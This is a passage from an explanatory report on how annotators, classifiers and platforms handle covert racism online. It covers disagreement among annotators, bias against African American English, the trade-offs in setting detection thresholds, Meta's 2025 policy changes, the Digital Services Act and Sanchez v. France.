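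Disagreement also limits what researchers can conclude from an F1 score. A program that copied Ana's labels exactly would have an F1 score of 0.67 against Ben's, although Ana may be just as good a judge. A program that scored 0.9 against Ben's labels would mainly have learned to reproduce Ben's judgments. Many datasets label each post by majority vote, which reduces any one person's influence but hides how close the vote was.

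It appears to be harder to agree on whether hate is implicit than on whether a post is hateful. For *ParsHate* (2026), three native Persian speakers labelled 10,000 tweets, following written guidelines refined in a pilot. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful and 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit. The two figures measure agreement on different questions, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large given that the annotators and tweets were the same.

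### Who disagrees, and why

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five of the posts were anti-Black but contained no slurs or swear words. In one, the writer asked why there was no white history month, and in another, the writer presented a dislike of Black doctors as a personal preference. The participants then answered questions about themselves and their beliefs.

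The table shows how their answers related to their ratings of these five posts. A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and d is the difference between two groups' average ratings, measured in standard deviations.

| Annotator's characteristic | Rated posts offensive | Rated posts racist |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score for racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | r = −0.57 |
| Stronger belief that hate speech is harmful | r = 0.45 | r = 0.53 |
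| Stronger belief that offensive speech should be unrestricted | r = −0.39 | r = −0.47 |
| More conservative | r = −0.37 | r = −0.44 |
| Women compared with men | d = 0.32 | d = 0.34 |
| Black compared with white | d = 0.30 | No significant difference |

Annotators' beliefs mattered much more than their identity in how they rated the posts. Racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in racism ratings. The difference between women and men was equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.17, or about 3% of the variation. Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59.

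However, the strongest correlation is partly circular. The scale for racist beliefs covers denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities, and one of the five posts claimed that anti-Black racism wasn't a big deal. A person who agrees with that claim will probably score high on the scale and also see nothing racist in the post. Critics of the racial resentment scale argue that it may count some conservative opinions as prejudice, and the same objection could also be made to this scale. The result is good evidence that people's views on racism predict their labels, but it doesn't show whose labels are right.

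In a second study by Sap and colleagues, which was closer to ordinary annotation, 173 people rated 571 posts. Annotators with higher scores for racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist. The coefficient was smaller (−0.19), though the researchers calculated it differently and measured each belief with a single question. Some of these posts contained slurs, so the study is less informative about covert racism.

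The researchers also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, Google's toxicity service. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high for racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. This suggests that an automated system can match one group's ratings more closely than another's, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

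LLMs can also show political differences in what they judge hateful. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) gave LLMs personas with strong political positions and asked them to identify hateful content. The personas changed precision and recall in line with their ideology, but not overall accuracy. A platform that checked only accuracy would not notice if a model became stricter or more lenient.

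### Does personal experience change a label?

In October 2026, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed studied this disagreement in *Activating the Annotator*, using 30 generated posts that closely resemble covert racism. The posts were about immigration, religion and gender, contained no slurs or threats, and could pass as comments on policy or culture. The researchers chose posts that someone with experience of the targeted group would plausibly read differently from someone without it. Half of the 104 annotators had relevant personal experience, such as having migrated.

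These annotators felt the posts were more relevant to them but did not rate the posts as significantly more harmful. Recruiting people by background therefore made less difference than one might expect.

Asking annotators to think about their own experience had a clearer effect. Before labelling, 60 of them read a short story about a related dispute and discussed it with a chatbot, which asked about their lives. An LLM turned each conversation into a first-person account that the annotator could consult while working. The other 44 labelled the posts without this preparation. The interviewed group rated the posts as more harmful on average (3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78) and called more of them clearly harmful (17.3 percent, compared with 9.5 percent).

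The interviewed annotators also agreed with one another less than the others did. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.07 for them and 0.11 for the others. Both figures are close to zero, largely because the researchers had selected posts that would divide people. In a sample of written explanations, the share of annotators who relied only on a post's literal wording fell from 41 to 13 percent, and the share who drew on their own position or knowledge rose from 21 to 51 percent.

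Munir and colleagues argue that the lower agreement makes it less likely that the interviews simply nudged people towards calling posts harmful. This is reasonable, but nudging only some annotators would also have lowered agreement. Even so, the experiment shows that the same post can receive different labels depending on what annotators do just before they read it.

### Training coders until they agree

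One response to disagreement is to give annotators detailed instructions and practice until they label posts the same way. Dávila Gordillo and colleagues did this in Ecuador. Their codebook gave general definitions of covert and overt racism, then rules and examples for each, then advice on unclear tweets. The researchers revised it as they discussed practice tweets with their two coders, and found covert racism one of the hardest things to label.

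When the coders then labelled 2,750 tweets independently, kappa was 0.9. If they used the three categories in about the same proportions as the final dataset, they agreed on roughly 94 percent of the tweets and differed on about 150. Even if all of those disagreements involved covert racism, kappa for that category alone would have been about 0.86. The coders therefore agreed closely on covert racism as well as on slurs, which are easier to agree on.

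Consistent labels give a classifier a pattern to learn, and other researchers can read the definition and dispute it. The codebook also gives coders local knowledge they might lack, such as the tradition of portraying Indigenous people as puppets of someone else. It replaces the vague question of whether a tweet is racist with more specific questions about what the tweet implies.

But agreement after training mainly shows that the coders understood the instructions the same way. If the codebook had told them to label all criticism of CONAIE, the Indigenous confederation, as covertly racist, two careful coders could also have reached 0.9. Coders who discuss their mistakes with the same researchers may also pick up habits that are not in the codebook. A stronger test would be to give the codebook to new coders who had never met the team, and to ask Indigenous Ecuadorians whether they agreed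 with the labels.

The annotator training for *ImpliHateVid* (2025), a dataset of hateful videos, is an especially clear example of how instruction can shape labels. Experts labelled 50 videos, four students labelled the same ones, and supervisors then discussed the "incorrect cases" with the students. A student who noticed something the experts had missed would presumably have been counted as wrong at first.

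Annotators can also agree with others on their team but label posts differently from another team. Yin and Zubiaga describe a comparison of datasets in which the posts one team called hate speech were very different from those another team called hate speech or racism. Even a kappa of 0.9 within each team would not make their labels interchangeable.

### Keeping the disagreement

Some researchers treat disagreement among annotators as information. They publish every annotator's labels instead of a single label for each post, then train a model to predict how each annotator, or each group of annotators, would judge a new post.

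Suppose 20 members of the targeted group and 80 other people label a post. If 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 consider it racist, that is only 40 of 100 people, so a majority vote would label the post not racist. A model trained on the two groups' separate labels could instead predict that 80 percent of the targeted group and 30 percent of everyone else would call it racist. A moderator would then know that the post was disputed and who was likely to object.

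In the second study in *Annotators with Attitudes*, six people rated each post, two of them Black. Two people are far too few to estimate what Black readers in general think of a post, so a model has to combine labels from many posts.

Group averages are also a poor guide to individuals. Munir and colleagues cite research in which a model predicted a person's labels much better from that person's earlier judgements than from demographic information. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) makes a related point about reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. People within the same community view these slurs differently, so there is no single in-group judgement for a model to learn.

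A platform that can predict who would object to a post must still decide what to do about it. Someone has to decide whose judgement counts, and how much weight to give annotators who see no racism in the post because they share its assumptions.

A codebook is more useful for measuring how much covert racism a conversation contains, because counting requires a fixed definition. Keeping each annotator's labels separate is more useful for deciding which disputed posts a person should review. Researchers can do both by having several people apply a codebook and publishing all their labels.

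### Posts in African American English

Annotators can also mistake an unfamiliar way of speaking for hostility. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. It has its own grammar and vocabulary, including some words that outsiders consider rude.

In a 2019 study, Sap and colleagues examined two widely used datasets with about 125,000 labelled tweets in total. Twitter doesn't record users' race, so they estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and census data on the places where those tweets were posted. The more a tweet resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely annotators were to have labelled it offensive in one dataset (r = 0.42) or abusive in the other (r = 0.35).

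Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. One labelled 46.3 percent of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of inoffensive tweets in English associated with white users. On a separate collection of tweets by people who had reported their own race, Black users' tweets were 1.5 times as likely as white users' to be labelled offensive.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found similar differences with simple classifiers trained on five datasets. One classifier labelled 17.3 percent of tweets by likely users of African American English as offensive, compared with 6.5 percent of tweets by likely users of white-aligned English. It labelled 4.9 percent and 1.9 percent, respectively, as hate speech. The main exception was a category for racism, which one classifier assigned slightly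 more often to the white-aligned tweets.

Neither study had people check the large collections of unlabelled tweets, so some of the difference could be due to the tweets' content. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared tweets that contained the same word, either a reclaimed slur or a common sexist insult. The gap usually shrank but did not disappear, so vocabulary explains part of the difference but probably not all of it.

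An experiment by Sap and colleagues shows that annotators contribute to the problem. Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5 percent of AAE tweets could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1 percent among workers who were told the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1 percent among those asked to consider the writer's likely race. Some workers may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three-quarters of the workers were white, but recruiting more Black annotators might not solve the problem. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts, while conservatives rated the posts as somewhat more racist.

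Later work suggests that the problem persists, at least in older or specialised models. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran toxic-bert, a widely used public classifier, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the others, and AAE tweets were more likely to score above almost any threshold. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and tested only one model, which its developers no longer recommend.

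*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in reward models, which developers use to score an LLM's answers during training. These models often gave lower scores to African American language than to equivalent mainstream English. Their scores also matched human preferences about 4 percentage points less often for texts in African American language.

Developers can reduce the gap. Iftimie and Zinn (2025), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, found that simple corrections sometimes worked, but their success depended heavily on how researchers had assembled the training data. Information about the writer can also help. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* reports that GPT-4o, when given this information, recognised that people judge reclaimed slurs differently when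 members of the targeted group use them. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, a larger comparison with 1,854 human participants, found that advanced models came close to human judgement but still had biases related to demographics and particular words.

### Why catching more covert racism can silence more harmless posts

The easiest way to make an existing classifier catch more covert racism is to lower the score threshold at which it flags a post. Covertly racist posts tend to score low because they contain no slurs. Harmless posts in African American English (AAE) often score higher than other harmless posts, so lowering the threshold is likely to get many of them wrongly flagged too.

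Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless AAE posts and 1 percent of other harmless posts, and these rates rise to 20 and 5 percent after the platform lowers the threshold. The ratio between the groups improves from 5 to 1 to 4 to 1, but the classifier now wrongly flags 1,500 more of every 10,000 harmless AAE posts.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that a detector with a higher threshold flags fewer of a community's ordinary posts but also protects its members less from abuse. A detector can also make both kinds of error. The commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues tested all missed implicit hate, and they also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and harmless content about Black people.

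If the training labels used a broader definition of racism, annotators would have to look for stereotypes, jokes and insinuations, which require more interpretation than slurs do. They could mislabel a joke between Black friends as racist, or a post by someone describing the racism they had experienced, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to make the same mistakes.

A classifier that distinguishes covert racism from harmless dialect could avoid this trade-off, catching more covert racism without flagging more harmless posts. Sabadin and colleagues cite an early test on HateCheck in which four systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly judged only about 18 to 40 percent of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. The systems had probably seen many examples of friendly swearing but few of reclaimed slurs, so developers could add harmless AAE posts to the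 training data, labeled by people who know the dialect. They could also measure false alarms separately for AAE before and after they extend a detector to covert racism.

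## How platform rules and enforcement treat covert content

Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube all ban some covert racism, including certain stereotypes. But a moderator can judge a post only after software or a user notices it, and software, users and moderators are all more likely to miss covert posts than slurs. In January 2025 Meta narrowed its rule and began to require more certainty before its software removes a post. Removal figures don't measure how much racism the platforms miss, and people disagree about whether companies should remove covert racism that is legal.

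### From the rule to the sanction

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes how the company enforced its rules in the second half of 2025:

1. Software checks a post before it appears, looking at keywords, images, descriptions and sound.
2. If the software is confident that the post breaks a rule, it removes the post. If it only suspects so, it sends the post to a moderator. Otherwise the post goes online.
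3. Users can report the post, and software may send videos with many views to moderators for another check.
4. A moderator can remove the post, leave it up, or keep it out of the For You feed, TikTok's main page of recommended videos.
5. The user can appeal. TikTok bans accounts for repeated or severe violations.

A post like the AfD's about "cultural enrichers" could pass the first check because it contains no obviously hateful word. TikTok does use programs that analyze context, and has started to use LLMs. However, it reserves automatic removal for the clearest violations, such as nudity, and treats hate speech as a subject that needs human understanding. A moderator would therefore see the post only if the software flagged it, a user reported it or it became popular.

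X uses a similar mix of keyword patterns and trained models, according to its *California Terms of Service Report* (2025). Its model for detecting abuse learns from violations that X found in the past. If moderators have mostly missed covert racism, the model has few examples to learn from and will probably miss it too.

User reports could fill this gap, and the Australian Online Hate Prevention Institute considers them the most effective way to find new forms of hate. But someone has to see the post, understand it and object to it. Followers of a far-right page may understand a code and approve of it, and an outsider may see only a remark about cookies. Reports may matter even more in Britain since X changed its terms there, as Open Terms Archive records in *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* (2026).

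User reports don't help remove covert hate if moderators read the rules literally. In December 2021, a Facebook page posted an edited cartoon of the Pied Piper in which the rats leaving the Croatian town of Knin stood for ethnic Serbs. Users reported it 397 times, but about 40 moderators decided it broke no rule. Meta removed it only after a user appealed to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its decisions. The Board concluded in 2022 that the moderators had looked for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats.

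Platforms sometimes leave up overt racism as well. WireByte's *X Draws Criticism Over Refusal to Remove Racist Posts Targeting UK Politicians* (2026) reports that researchers from British Future, a think tank, flagged 30 posts containing racist slurs to X, which refused to remove most of them. The sample is small and selected, but if X rejects reports about slurs, reports about covert racism, such as a sarcastic compliment, seem unlikely to succeed.

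### What the four companies' rules cover

Meta's current rule is in its *Hateful conduct* policy, and YouTube's is in its *Hate speech policy*. X has a one-sentence ban on attacking people for characteristics such as race, supported by a longer policy. TikTok (2024) banned "explicit or implicit content that attacks a protected group". It has since revised its guidelines, most recently in September 2026 (TikTok, *Community Guidelines*, 2026).

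| Platform | Stereotypes | Coded terms | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Bans dehumanising stereotypes with a history of use in intimidation or violence | Treats some words as stand-ins for a protected group, depending on local use | Protected only from the most severe attacks |
| TikTok, 2024 rules | Banned implicit attacks, and could stop recommending posts that indirectly demeaned a group | Covered if they amounted to an implicit attack | Immigration status protected |
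| X | Bans degrading stereotypes and those that incite fear, but may only limit their reach | Bans hateful symbols, with no general rule on coded words | Immigration status not listed, but national origin and ethnicity are |
| YouTube | Bans stereotypes that promote hatred, including those presented as fact | No general rule, but implied calls for violence count as threats | Immigration status protected |

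Meta's rule on stereotypes is the most specific. Its examples include Blackface, the claim that Jews control the media, and references to Dalits (members of India's lowest castes) as menial labourers. These examples help moderators make consistent decisions, but they omit some stereotypes that matter in particular countries, such as the portrayal of Indigenous Ecuadorians as puppets. YouTube's wording could cover more stereotypes, but moderators have to decide whether each one promotes hatred.

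TikTok broadened its hate speech rules over time. According to The Future of Free Speech (2023), a research institute, TikTok's guidelines banned only incitement to hatred in early January 2020, and later that month they also banned slurs and hateful ideologies. In October, TikTok (2020) promised to curb coded language and symbols that can normalise hateful speech. The comments users later left under the video of Elon Musk's gesture suggest that this was difficult.

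Bans on slurs don't easily cover coded terms. Meta defines slurs as words that "inherently" create exclusion and intimidation, and "skype" and "juice" do not. The company keeps a separate list of slurs for each market, and staff must collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content containing a term before adding it, according to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*. This is a sensible safeguard against banning ordinary words, but new or rare terms could circulate for some time before staff have enough examples. Meta's provision on stand-ins suits codes better because it accounts for ordinary words that refer to a protected group.

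Meta bans only "direct attacks" on people, not attacks on concepts or institutions, so a post attacking Islam is usually allowed and a post attacking Muslims may not be, even if readers take them to mean the same thing. The distinction protects criticism of religion, but it also makes it easy to rephrase hostility toward Muslims as hostility toward Islam.

YouTube's policy comes closer to addressing what the Spanish parties did on Facebook. It applies to links, so a creator can't avoid it by putting hateful material on another website and linking to it. In rare cases, YouTube may also penalise a creator who abuses a group across several videos or repeatedly encourages the audience to behave abusively. This lets moderators consider a pattern that a single post doesn't reveal. However, YouTube makes exceptions for material in the public interest, including campaign speeches, which could exempt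 some of what parties publish.

Platform rules differ most on immigrants. YouTube lists immigration status alongside race and religion, and TikTok included it in the definition of hate speech it gave to California, but X doesn't list it. A moderator at X could still treat an attack on "Afghans" as an attack on national origin, but an attack on "migrants" is harder to fit under its rule.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

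On 7 January 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech rule "hateful conduct" and removed many of its provisions. Some of the changes affect claims that far-right pages often make about immigrants:

| Claim | Rule before January 2025 | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants are violent criminals | Banned | Banned |
| Immigrants are thieves | Banned | Not covered, though the same claim about an ethnic group is |
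| Immigrants have bad hygiene | Banned | Not covered, though the same claim about an ethnic group is |

Meta now treats claims about theft and dirtiness as insults, a less severe category, and its rule on insults does not protect people on the basis of immigration status. Meta would therefore probably allow España 2000's slogan "more immigrants, more delinquency" today. The rule also explicitly allows for insulting language in discussions of political subjects such as immigration.

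The old rule listed "uneducated" and "ignorant" among its examples of banned generalisations about a protected group. The current rule mentions stupidity and intellectual capacity, but not education or ignorance. Because the examples are not exhaustive, a moderator could still classify the tweet telling Indigenous Ecuadorians to educate their people out of their ignorance as an insult, but the text offers less support for that decision.

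Meta changed its enforcement at the same time. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* that automated systems would focus on illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta would wait for a user to report a post. It would also require a higher level of confidence before its systems removed anything. Both changes are likely to leave more covert racism online, because users report it less reliably than slurs and classifiers are less certain about it.

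Meta's main reason was that it had been removing too many harmless posts. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that accidentally censoring "just 1% of posts" would affect millions of people, as The Blaze reported. Kaplan's figures suggest that the actual rate was lower, at less than 0.2 percent of all posts. He wrote that Meta removed less than 1 percent of posts each day in December 2024 and that 10 to 20 percent of those removals may have been mistakes. Because Meta was removing millions of posts a day, that would still mean hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals daily.

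Kaplan also argued that people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. This argument supports allowing more political speech even if moderators make no mistakes. It is also more relevant to the changes to the written rule, because a company can reduce mistakes without permitting the claim that immigrants are dirty.

Meta had also started using LLMs to recheck some posts before removing them. This can prevent wrongful removals, but it can't find covert racism that was never flagged. To find it, an LLM would have to review posts that other systems had passed, which would cost more and produce more false alarms. For covert racism, the choice of which posts the model reviews matters at least as much as the choice of model. The Oversight Board held a consultation on LLMs in moderation in 2026.

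### Why removal figures don't show what Facebook missed

Facebook reportedly acted on 5.8 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.3 million in the last quarter of 2025, a fall of 78 percent. The later figure is about half of what Facebook removed in the first quarter of 2018, when its detection technology was much less advanced.

Fewer mistakes could explain only part of the decline. If the error rate was 20 percent, the top of Kaplan's range, avoiding every mistake would have prevented about 1.2 million of the 5.8 million removals, but the total fell by 4.5 million. Kaplan's estimate covers removals of all kinds, and the error rate for hate speech may have been higher, but it would have to be almost 78 percent to account for the whole decline.

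The narrower rule and the greater reliance on user reports probably explain much of the rest. People may also have posted less hate speech, although there is no obvious reason to expect such a large decrease. The totals alone can't distinguish these explanations. In this invented example, Facebook removes 1.3 million posts in both versions of late 2025, but misses over seven times as many in one as in the other:

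| Period | Hateful posts | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10 million | 5 million | 0.8 million | 5 million |
| Late 2025, weaker enforcement | 10 million | 1.2 million | 0.1 million | 8.8 million |
| Late 2025, less hate speech | 2.4 million | 1.2 million | 0.1 million | 1.2 million |

A rule change further complicates the comparison, because once Meta permits a claim, posts that make it no longer violate the rules and leaving them up does not count as missing them.

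Other figures that platforms publish have similar limits. TikTok (2025) reported that automation found and took down more than 85 percent of the content the company removed, but this figure excludes anything that went unnoticed. TikTok also reported restoring fewer than 5 percent of the videos it removed in late 2025. This is weak evidence that its removals were accurate, because some people whose videos were wrongly removed may not have appealed.

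Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules, by having people review a sample. This is better than counting removals because the sample can include posts that nobody reported. The estimate still depends on what the rules prohibit and on whether reviewers recognise covert racism. Outside researchers could avoid the dependence on Meta's rules by labelling a random sample of posts from before and after a rule change under one fixed definition.

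### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a European Union law that has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. It requires platforms to let users report illegal content, to give reasons when they remove a post, and to offer a way to appeal. It doesn't define hate speech, leaving that mainly to other EU and national laws, and it doesn't require platforms to remove legal posts.

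The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take steps to reduce them. X (2025) says its assessment covers its recommendation systems and effects on fundamental rights, elections and public debate. Legal but covertly racist posts could therefore fall within the DSA if a platform's recommendations spread them widely, though the platform would still have considerable freedom to decide what to do about them.

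The DSA Transparency Database is a public record of the reasons platforms give for removals. According to its *Statement of reason details* (2026), TikTok removed one item for harassment in May 2026 after someone reported it. Another entry from that month concerns a text post that software both detected and judged. In both cases, TikTok acted on its own rules without deciding whether the content was illegal. Researchers can use such records to study how platforms make decisions, but the database has no entries for posts that platforms never noticed.

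The NATO-accredited Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence looked for effects of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) by comparing harmful Polish and Lithuanian Facebook posts from before and after the law. This comparison can show a change in what stays online, but it can't easily establish that the DSA caused it. Poland held a parliamentary election in October 2023 and Lithuania held two national elections in 2024, which probably affected what people wrote. A comparison with similar countries outside the EU would help, although platforms may apply the same changes there.

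### Sanchez v. France

National courts can also hold the owner of a page responsible for comments. In October 2011 Julien Sanchez, a parliamentary candidate for France's far-right Front National, used his public Facebook wall to mock a rival's unfinished website. Two followers replied with comments associating Muslims in Nîmes with drug dealing, prostitution and other crime. The rival's partner complained to the authorities.

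One commenter deleted his remarks within a day. Sanchez then asked his followers to be careful about what they wrote, but he left the other comments up. French courts convicted the two commenters and Sanchez of inciting hatred. They fined Sanchez €4,000, which an appeal court reduced to €3,000.

In May 2023, the European Court of Human Rights decided by 13 votes to 4 that Sanchez's conviction had not violated his freedom of expression. The majority considered the comments clearly unlawful. It also emphasised that he was an experienced politician, had chosen to make his wall public during an election campaign, and knew that some comments were controversial.

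The dissenting judges worried about the effect on other people's speech. If politicians can be punished for comments they haven't removed, they may feel obliged to monitor their pages constantly, delete anything doubtful or close the comments. The risk is greater for covert racism, because the owner of a page can't always tell whether a sarcastic remark is illegal. A rule that made owners liable only after someone had notified them of a specific comment would reduce this risk, but hateful comments could stay up if nobody complained.

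The ruling permits a country to punish a politician for followers' comments, which weakens the transfer of responsibility that the Spanish researchers described. It doesn't require other countries to do the same, and it doesn't make politicians responsible for lawful comments. It also shows that judges will sometimes treat hostility expressed through association as incitement, since the comments about Nîmes, like the Spanish pages, relied heavily on linking Muslims to crime.

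### Should platforms remove covert racism that is legal?

One argument for removing covert racism is that it can do much of the same harm as overt racism. A person who repeatedly sees posts portraying their group as dirty or criminal may feel unwelcome whether or not the posts contain slurs. A platform that bans only slurs also favors people who can express the same prejudice politely. The German eye-tracking experiment supports this concern, since participants found subtler hostility more acceptable.

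Supporters of removal can also point out that a company's decision is much less serious than a criminal conviction. The user can still publish the post elsewhere, including on Gab, which allows anything legal in the United States. This argument is weaker when a few companies control access to most of the audience. Losing a Facebook page may harm a small party more than a €3,000 fine would.

The main argument against removing covert content is that moderators often can't know what a post means. They may remove an honest complaint about immigration policy, and people who want less immigration could reasonably object to moderators who assumed their stated reasons were a cover for prejudice. A broader ban could also give a company more power over political debate, and the false alarms on African American English suggest that it could silence some of the people it was meant to protect.

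Opponents of removal also argue that people should see and answer objectionable ideas. Removing a party's covertly racist posts may make the party look more moderate to voters than it is. But much of the work of answering would fall to the people the posts target, who may tire of it.

These objections apply mainly to ambiguous posts. If an account repeatedly uses "skypes" alongside antisemitic symbols, a moderator can be fairly confident about what the word means, and removal is easier to justify. A single post asking a party's supporters whether they are fed up with "cultural enrichers" is harder to judge because it is both an insult to migrants and a campaign message about immigration.

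Platforms can reduce a post's distribution instead of deleting it. X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy allows it to keep a post out of search results and timelines and to block likes and replies. X's *Singapore Online Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that X also does not recommend "marginally abusive" posts or posts that software has flagged as possible violations but no person has reviewed. TikTok can exclude a video from the For You feed but leave it viewable to people who visit the account.

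Wrongly restricting a post's reach does less damage than wrongly deleting it, so a platform can reasonably restrict posts on weaker evidence. But the writer may still lose most of their audience because of a suspicion that nobody has checked. TikTok lets users appeal when it makes a post ineligible for recommendation, and X labels posts that it restricts for breaking its rules and accepts appeals against the labels. Users should also be able to appeal when a post is restricted only because software flagged it as suspicious.

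Reduced distribution also works better for some audiences than others. It can stop a covertly racist video from reaching children who search for a game, which is how some far-right videos on TikTok reached them. It would have made less difference to the Spanish parties' pages if most of their readers were committed followers who visited the pages deliberately.
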